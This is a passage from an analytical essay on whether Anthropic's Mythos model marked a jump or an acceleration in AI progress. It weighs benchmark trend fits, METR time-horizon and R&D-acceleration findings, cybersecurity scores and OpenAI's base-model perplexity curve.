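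Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos well, so the error bars are large, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. It also reran the analysis using only the data available at each earlier release, because a method that found a break at every new model would be useless. Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but did not know whether future models would continue at the faster rate.

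### Opus 4.7 on the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos. The system card for Opus 4.7 has a simpler calculation, which doesn't need a breakpoint. Anthropic fitted one line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far above it the two new models lay. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months

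Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month, which is within the usual scatter.

The earlier rate was about 15.6 points a year in the Mythos card and is 13.6 here, probably because Anthropic corrected a mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic had set the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points, but Epoch AI gives that score to the original June version. The mistake stretched the scale, which inflated the lead and the yearly rate by the same factor, so it does not change the slope ratio or the number of months ahead.

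According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several key benchmarks. But it is evidence against the view that all of Anthropic's progress had sped up. If every Anthropic model had improved at 4.28 times the old rate from Opus 4.6 onwards, Opus 4.7 would have been about 8.6 points above the old line. Even with the lower ratio and the earlier breakpoint, it would have been about 4.6 points above. The slope ratio can't reflect this evidence, because the method leaves out models that don't set a record, and Opus 4.7 didn't beat Mythos.

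In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi concluded that Mythos was above the trend because of its extra size. If a new method or a better set of RL tasks had produced the lead, Anthropic could presumably have used it for Opus 4.7 too. This is a good argument, but the two models were released only nine days apart, so Anthropic may have decided how to train Opus 4.7 before it knew what had worked for Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly suggests that Mythos arrived too late to help Anthropic's staff much with Opus 4.7.

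Opus 4.7 also can't show whether Anthropic's best models will keep improving at the faster rate. Anthropic would need another model of Mythos's size to show that.

### Five months ahead of Anthropic, one or two ahead of the industry

The lead looks much smaller when Mythos is compared with other companies' models. Epoch AI hadn't published an ECI score for Mythos that spring, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one in three ways.

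| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scores on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same with SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion of Anthropic's AECI scores | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

On two of the three estimates, Mythos could be exactly on trend.

As a commenter on Todd's article points out, a conversion from AECI to ECI uses Anthropic's own data, so choosing between the indexes is only partly a question of which one to trust. The conversion mainly expands the comparison to include OpenAI and Google, which had been ahead of Anthropic. The next table compares two Claude models with Epoch AI's industry trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models.

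| Model | ECI | Industry trend on that date | Distance from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 155.2 | 157.0 | 1.5 months behind |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 161 | 159.3 | 1.5 months ahead |

Anthropic thus gained about three months on the industry in two months. That was an unusual step for one company, but half of it was catching up. The clearest case is mathematics, where a large gain for Anthropic was a small one for the industry. Mythos scored 97.6% on the USAMO, which was 55 points above Opus 4.6 but only about 2 points above the 95.2% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

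That leaves about two of the five months to explain. Some of that may be measurement error, since a 2-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either index. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight to programming and agentic work and that progress in mathematics has more influence on the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also work harder to improve its scores on its own internal benchmarks.

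The conversion is disputed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Naam, who published one version, had Claude do the calculation, and that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. Todd was told that an estimate of about 161 is slightly too high because the conversion doesn't fully correct for Anthropic's scaling mistake. A lower score would bring Mythos even closer to the trend.

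Mythos's lead over the industry also depends on which date is used, because *How good is Mythos?* dates Mythos by its announcement and all other models by their public release. Dating Mythos one or two months later could eliminate that lead, but the model would still be well above Anthropic's own trend.

Forecasters who want to know how quickly the world's best AI is improving should compare Mythos with the whole industry, where the evidence for a jump is weak. Earlier Claude models are a better comparison for judging what a larger base model and more RL can do, because they share more of Mythos's data and training methods. Zvi also prefers the comparison within one company. However, some of Anthropic's gain may have come from adopting methods that its rivals already used, rather than from the larger base model or additional RL.

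### METR runs out of long tasks

A time horizon estimate might have settled the question, but METR had too few long tasks to make a precise one. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to be useful at that level.

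Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released two months later should reach about 18 hours, and a model five months ahead of that trend should reach about 47 hours. Both figures lie inside METR's interval, so the test can't distinguish an ordinary release from a jump of the size Anthropic measured.

Some people instead estimated time horizons from the AECI, which had closely matched METR's results for earlier models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos and 18.8 for Opus 4.7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the slope ratio to predict 87 hours for Mythos. The second forecast for Mythos is more than double the first, although both use the same index. Neither is a measurement, and METR's tasks couldn't have confirmed either, because the longest takes a person 30 hours.

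The horizon at an 80% success rate depends on shorter tasks, and METR has many more of those. The AECI predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos. Todd thought a result of about 6 hours would mean six months of progress in two months, and called the 80% horizon one of the main things to watch.

### Two opposite readings of the cybersecurity scores

Anthropic made its strongest claims about cybersecurity, and outsiders reached opposite conclusions about them. Both outside analyses measured how many months Mythos was ahead of the trend across a collection of tests.

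| Analysis | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?*, May 2026 | 0.75 months ahead | 1.36 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

*How good is Mythos?* puts the model only 2.6 months ahead even at the 90th percentile, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

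Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models on two simulated attacks on computer networks. In May, no model had completed the harder one. By Epoch AI's June article, the April version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model had still not completed it.

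The tests had also changed. Scores on many of those available in May were close to the maximum. Epoch AI's index covers about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and much of Mythos's lead comes from four of them.

Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on known software flaws. *How good is Mythos?* treats this result as its best evidence against a large jump, because Mythos was almost exactly on the trend and the benchmark seemed to have room for higher scores. Epoch AI thinks there was hardly any room left. It found that about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely to be solved as intended, and suspects that unclear instructions lower the highest achievable score further. If so, two models of very different ability could both score a little over 80%.

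Epoch AI's analysis is more convincing for the April version because it had better tests of that version. But its index mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws that someone has already found. Epoch AI is much less sure how far Mythos improved at finding new ones. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to look for them, so the rise may be partly due to more searching.

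A seven-month lead in one field is compatible with an overall lead of one or two months. One would also expect such a lead if Anthropic had deliberately trained the model for this work.

### What could have caused it

Anthropic describes Mythos's training only in general terms. It pretrained the model on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then did "substantial post-training". It doesn't disclose the parameter count, training compute or amount of RL. Any more specific claim comes from one unexplained statement by Anthropic or from outsiders' inferences.

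| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mythos is well above Anthropic's earlier trend | Documented in two system cards, with large error bars |
| Human research advances contributed to the gains | Anthropic's statement, with details only for outside reviewers |
| The base model is much larger than Opus | Inferred from the price and a leak |
| Training took about 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs | Guessed from Anthropic's supply of chips |
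| Anthropic added new RL tasks in cybersecurity | Inferred from which scores rose most |

Two clues suggest that Mythos has a larger base model than Opus. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Price is an imperfect guide, since a company short of chips may charge more for any model it can offer only in small amounts. Leaked information also placed Mythos in a new tier above Opus, called Capybara.

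Greenblatt estimated the compute in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which he published just before the announcement. He first guessed about 10²⁷ FLOPs, then lowered this to about 5 × 10²⁶. His starting point was a data centre that could supply Anthropic with about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOPs a month at full speed. He assumed that Anthropic used a third of it for three months, at 30% of full speed:

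1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

A commenter who assumed a different set of chips running at 40% of full speed got 1.3 × 10²⁷. This method is precise to within about a factor of two or three at best.

Neither of Greenblatt's compute figures would be exceptional for the industry. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that 10²⁷ FLOPs is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs would predict, and the revised figure is half that. But Anthropic could still have made an unusually large increase in compute over its own earlier models, whose compute is also unknown. Such an increase would be consistent with Mythos Preview being far ahead of Anthropic's trend but only slightly ahead of the industry's, and with Opus 4.7 falling on the old trend line.

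Greenblatt expected better pretraining to have a moderate multiplier effect on RL, an interaction also seen in the controlled experiments on small models. He also expected the gains to feel especially large in skills where RL helps less. The scores give that second prediction mixed support. The odds of a correct answer doubled on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on knowledge, but rose much less on GPQA and MMMLU. Scores on those two tests were already above 90%, though, which left little room for a gain to show.

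**Better RL tasks.** Beren bases his case for targeted RL on the uneven gains, which were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. He considers cybersecurity close to ideal for RL because practice material is plentiful and a computer can check whether an attack succeeded far more easily than it can devise one. Anthropic already had the software for training models on programming, and its safety tests had given it experience with cybersecurity tasks. Mythos's programming skill would also have supplied the early successes that RL needs. He suspects that Anthropic also trained the model on tasks similar to GraphWalks to teach it to use long texts.

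This explains the uneven gains better than size alone does, and it can also be tested. Beren expects that existing openly available base models could reach a similar level in cybersecurity with the same kind of training, probably within a year. If smaller models do so, the larger base model wasn't essential for that skill. However, his argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for the rise across the AECI as a whole.

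**Human research.** Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its researchers. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that AI models hadn't helped them significantly, but it won't describe the advances because it considers the details sensitive. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since a better pretraining method or a better way to build RL tasks would also be a human research advance. Anthropic made the statement to answer a different question, whether AI had started to speed up its own development.

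Outside estimates support Anthropic on that question. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools were speeding up overall progress at the leading companies by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. Six months of work at 1.2 times the usual speed would put a company about 1.2 months ahead, but Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, but that was with Mythos itself, not the weaker models they had while building it. Greenblatt also doubts that figure, and in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he puts the real gain closer to 1.55 times.

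Greenblatt does object to Anthropic's argument that if AI had caused the bend, earlier models would be responsible, and Mythos is the model it has to assess. He replies that this should be more worrying, because if weaker models could already speed up research that much, Mythos should speed it up even more.

**Chance and catching up.** Todd considers two explanations most plausible. One is an unusually large increase in training compute, and the other is a fluke or a catch-up. The industry comparison supports the catch-up. A pure fluke is less likely, because the gains appear on many separate tests, including ones that outsiders ran.

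Most likely, a larger base model raised most scores somewhat, targeted RL raised a few of them a lot, and Anthropic caught up with its rivals in mathematics. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. Anthropic could find out by giving Opus's base model the same RL as Mythos, or by giving Mythos's base model only the older RL tasks, but it hasn't published any such comparison.

The proportions matter less when estimating the size of the effect. If Anthropic's other improvements continued at their usual pace, it gained at most roughly the whole lead of about five months from combining a larger base model with its newest RL. That would be a clear jump in level for one company, but well short of the 18-month lead that Greenblatt had once thought possible for 2025.

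## Data from inside the companies on what followed

Nobody could tell from Mythos Preview alone whether Anthropic had made a one-time jump or started a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted that if Anthropic had briefly exceeded its usual growth in compute, later models would return to a slower pace, though possibly still a faster one than before Mythos Preview. Public releases were a poor test because there were few of them and the companies had better models in-house. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI published the prediction error of its base models since GPT-3.5.

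### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The analysis is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR did the work. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff was at the company between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

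Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

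METR used AECI scores, which readers can see in a chart, to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The comparison is similar to the slope ratio in the Mythos system card, but METR's later line covers about a year instead of two months.

| Analysis | Later growth divided by earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
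| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. So there is no strong statistical reason to prefer 1.9 to a much lower figure.

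METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Caution is also warranted because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rate look more impressive, and because its models now score close to the maximum on more of the benchmarks.

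METR's overall judgement of about 2 is also based on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with that figure. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded.

### Scores from unreleased models

A jump followed by the old rate would have produced a lower ratio than 1.9. Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend in April. If Anthropic had then returned to that trend's rate, its best model would still have been about five months ahead in October 2026, twelve months after METR's breakpoint. Using the same approximation as for the Mythos system card, this gives

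slope ratio = 1 + 5 / 12 ≈ 1.4

A ratio of 1.9 requires a lead of nearly eleven months. So on METR's main estimate, Anthropic's lead over its old trend roughly doubled in the six months after Mythos. This is approximate because METR fitted a line through many scores instead of using just the last one.

But 1.4 is also the figure METR got when it included all developers. In that analysis, a single jump would be enough to explain the data, so the case against a jump alone depends on whether 1.9 or 1.4 is more accurate.

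The unreleased models add considerable support for the higher figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, though he was always sceptical of this explanation. He thinks it no longer works once the internal models are included. After a single jump, the speed-up ratio should fall as months pass, because the same lead is spread over a longer time. But Anthropic's system cards had put the ratio at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 for a Haiku model, and the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

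With internal data, METR could also date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, so delays before a public launch no longer distort the trend.

Counting the internal models overstates how much independent evidence they add, though. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of them, which METR labels Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress. The two internal models are probably other versions of the same pretrained models.

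dprkay assumes that Model 4, another unreleased model, is a Mythos model because of its timing and high score. If its base model were larger than Mythos's, some of the rise after Mythos could be a second jump in level.

### A jump with a smaller speed-up

The capabilities of Anthropic's models may have jumped and also begun to improve faster. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. In the version without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fits the scores quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the line is 1.69 times as steep.

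The next table shows how hard it is to distinguish this from a change in slope alone. Each entry is the number of points above the old trend, which is assumed to rise 15 points a year. In the two columns with a jump, Anthropic gains 6 extra points in April 2026. In the last column, the rate rises to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025.

| Date | Jump, then old rate | Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | No jump, 1.9 times the old rate |
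|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| April 2027 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| October 2027 | 6 | 20 | 27 |

By October 2026 a jump alone is well below the other two, which are only about 3 points apart. An error of a point or two in a few scores, or a different choice of models, could hide that difference. It should grow to about 7 points by October 2027 if neither rate changes again.

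The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 is still the main reason to think a jump occurred. Better methods alone could explain that gap only if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with much less compute.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which appears to count against a jump from a much larger training run. But dprkay suggests that METR may mean only the change in slope. Compute could have grown at a steady rate over the year even if Mythos itself was above the trend. The public version of the compute data is too limited to check this.

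### One RL speed-up for each company

nostalgebraist has an explanation that depends on neither model size nor AI assistance. The industry record began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. When nostalgebraist separates the record by company, that change turns out to belong to OpenAI, whose models then led the industry and therefore set its trend.

Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025, after no acceleration in 2024. The change appears in both the ordinary ECI and the AECI. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company accelerated, so Anthropic caught up after its own acceleration and began to set the industry record.

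Each company therefore sped up once. If RL had doubled the whole industry's rate in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the record would now be rising at four times its original rate, but it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that the break in METR's chart may be the same RL speed-up, reaching Anthropic about a year late.

This fits the steady industry trend well. Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress for reasoning models was nearly the same in the year before GPT-5 as in the ten months after it, which include most of Anthropic's faster progress. It also fits the earlier finding that about half of Mythos's gain on the industry was catching up.

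The timing fits the argument less well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, eight months before METR's breakpoint. The argument holds only if Anthropic began to get the full benefit of RL later, perhaps because it needed more compute or better training tasks. That is plausible, since a company can offer a reasoning model long before it has scaled RL very far.

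METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out. A company could double its training compute every year but move much of it from pretraining to RL in one of those years. Its total compute would grow no faster that year, but its models might still improve faster if RL gives better returns. METR saw Anthropic's compute for each type of training, and outsiders would need those figures to test nostalgebraist's account.

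### AI assistance to research

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate it calls substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

This requires one cause to have taken over from another while the overall rate stayed about the same. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explains how that might happen in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so a company needs more and more research effort to maintain the faster pace, and it cannot hire quickly enough to provide that effort. AI assistance could therefore be the main reason that progress is still fast, even if something else started the acceleration.

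Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to help:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each contributes half of the old rate of progress, and compute keeps growing as before. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods contribute two thirds of the old rate, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
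2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, improvement depends on the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Easy improvements have been running out during several months of faster progress. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times as much labour.

Anthropic staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treats this as very loose evidence, because Greenblatt doubted the staff's earlier estimate for Mythos. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour mattered more than experiments, AI would not have to help nearly as much.

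METR got some more direct evidence from interviews. One researcher said colleagues now test many more ideas, including experiments that would once have taken too long to set up. Others gave different explanations. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring, and one of those two considers it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

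Anthropic came close to METR's conclusion. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

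OpenAI's records offer a check on claims about progress at Anthropic, since researchers at both companies have similar tools. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools grew about tenfold between July and November, and code per contributor rose with it, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off. If AI had doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a similar effect at OpenAI.

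This challenge is fair but not conclusive. OpenAI may be short of compute for experiments, in which case more code wouldn't produce more of them, but AI could still help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one. The levelling off still suggests that tenfold growth in AI use is a poor measure of how much faster research is going.

### How later models could separate the explanations

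METR's chart weakens the case for a jump followed by a return to the old rate, but it isn't enough to choose between the other accounts, which make different predictions about later models. The rates here again take the old rate to be 15 AECI points a year.

| Account | Anthropic's next models | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, then old rate | About 15 points a year, until another larger model | A similar jump when a company adds a much larger model |
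| Jump and smaller speed-up | About 25 points a year, after a one-time gain | A jump with a much larger model, and perhaps a modest speed-up |
| One RL speed-up for each company | A steady 29 or so points a year, with no further acceleration from this cause | One speed-up for companies late to scale RL, but no second one for OpenAI |
| AI assistance | At least the current rate for as long as AI's help keeps growing, and perhaps faster | A speed-up wherever researchers have similarly capable AI |

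OpenAI provides the best test of the last two explanations. Its progress had already sped up from RL in 2024, so a second lasting rise in its rate of progress would be hard to explain with nostalgebraist's account. AI assistance could explain it, but so could better base models, which OpenAI had just begun to produce.

### The prediction error of OpenAI's base models

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction errors of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to use prediction error in shared safety standards. It is also useful here because it measures pretraining separately from RL, whereas benchmark scores reflect both.

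The measure is log-perplexity, a base model's average prediction error on text it hasn't trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in the test gives

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

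where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n correct tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists three of OpenAI's scores. The last column converts each into a typical probability for the correct token, using the geometric mean.

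| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

Two METR researchers and a colleague soon fit two straight lines to the scores of 13 models over time (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Every model was scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall by 0.117 in nine months, which would take more than five years at the old rate.

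That comparison exaggerates the change because the old rate was close to zero, so almost any improvement would equal years of progress at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

The early record was also uneven. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. OpenAI made a large gain with GPT-4, saw little change for a long period, and then made another large gain in 2026.

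GPT-4.5 was the exception during the flat period. Mowshowitz reports that it scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. A trend line through only the best base model at each date would therefore have fallen faster before 2026 and bent less sharply.

### Possible causes of the 2026 bend

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) considers larger models and more compute, together with a backlog of research, the leading explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run.

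If gw is right, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then used the methods and computing capacity it had built up. In that case, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up that backlog. gw's account also shows how delayed improvements can arrive together, as some of Greenblatt's readers suggested in 2025.

**The training data may have become more like the test.** The test contains only code from OpenAI. The exact test files are not in the training data, but a company can still train on much more code, or on code with a similar style and structure. Log-perplexity on this test would then fall faster than on other kinds of text. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the things companies adjust.

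Better data can also produce a real gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public datasets and training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency with ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction error is hard to compare between models trained on different datasets. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a tiny fraction of what a flagship model uses, so the exact proportions may not apply to OpenAI's models.

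**Better methods.** OpenAI may have found ways, possibly with AI's help, to train a better base model with the same data and compute. AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the bend, because the line steepened in February and OpenAI's use of coding tools grew tenfold after July. It is a better candidate for improvements late in the year. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods and data from those of larger training runs.

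OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a total error of 240 on a passage of 300 tokens, an average of 0.8 per token. If a new method splits the same passage into 270 tokens and the total error stays the same, the average rises to 0.89. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat. It could not explain the fall in 2026 if all the recent models split text in the same way.

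The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, while Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Chance seems unlikely to explain the whole change, since the test is the same for every model, but it could shift the date of the bend and the ratio of 7.1.

OpenAI's base models have probably improved much faster since early 2026 than in the previous two years. But the 7.1 figure reflects how much the company's pretraining had stalled as much as how fast it is improving now.

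### What better base models added

RL produced large gains while OpenAI's base models barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their base models had about the same prediction error, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress at the industry's recent rate of 14 points a year. Not all of the gain came from RL, because o3 also used far more computation while answering.

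In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the contribution of base models more generally, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those whose base models had the same prediction error, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the record score for the whole group, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came without base models getting better at prediction. The result was similar whether he measured prediction error on code, web text or other pretraining data.

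The other half may not all be the direct effect of better base models, because developers usually improve pretraining and RL together. Companies with secret models may also have a different balance between the two. Still, the estimate fits the controlled experiments, in which both stages mattered and a better base model gained more from RL.

RL seems to have driven most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, and better base models then seem to have helped keep the industry's progress fast. If capability had followed OpenAI's log-perplexity directly, the company's progress would have been very slow until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast. But its progress was plainly not very slow before then, and growth in METR's time horizons showed no clear sign of speeding up again in 2026.

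OpenAI's models are important evidence about combining large base models with large-scale RL, because by 2026 the company had years of experience with large-scale RL and applied it to base models that were improving quickly again. If gains from pretraining and RL multiplied strongly, a large burst of progress should have followed. The broad measures don't show one, though they combine OpenAI's models with other companies' and may miss a smaller effect.

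An index made mostly of easier problems could miss an effect limited to the hardest ones, recording only a modest gain when a model first becomes able to do original mathematics. Pachocki associates a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error. A smooth fall in error can help forecast how strong a base model will be, but not when a particular skill will become useful.

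In December, Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026) likewise emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out RL. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A lower number for one company does not mean that its base model is better.

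### Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most useful public model for checking whether Mythos kept its lead. In April, Opus 4.7 was far below Mythos. By September, according to dprkay, Opus 5.5 was close to the line through the Mythos models. In these refits, Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29, so the two lines would soon meet if both rates continued.

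Anthropic brought much of Mythos's gain to its Opus models within about six months. If Mythos's lead had come only from its extra size, Opus should have stayed well behind. Anthropic may have made Opus larger, improved its training, or used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, though dprkay considers distillation only a partial explanation. The improvement in Opus counts against a return to the old rate of progress across all of Anthropic's models, but it fits either a lasting acceleration or Opus catching up with Mythos.

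Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, after METR had finished its work at Anthropic, so it is not one of the public models in METR's analysis. It is a better test than Opus 5.5 of whether Anthropic's largest models will keep improving at the faster rate, because it is a successor to Mythos. An AECI score well below the 29-point line would suggest a jump with a smaller speed-up. A score on the line would be less decisive, because a mixture of jump and slope change predicts nearly the same result this soon after Mythos.

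The clearest figures for GPT-6 are about its base model. Mowshowitz calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap in pretraining and reports a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. One user, Grendel1209, judges GPT-6.2 somewhat less usable than Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That comparison does not measure GPT-6.2's gain over earlier OpenAI models, but it suggests that OpenAI's much better base model did not put it far ahead of Anthropic.

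## How far one release should change a forecast

Forecasters had to respond to Mythos Preview in April, months before anyone could compare it with its successors. They could start with the history of technology, which gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps and what tends to happen afterwards.

### Jumps in past technologies

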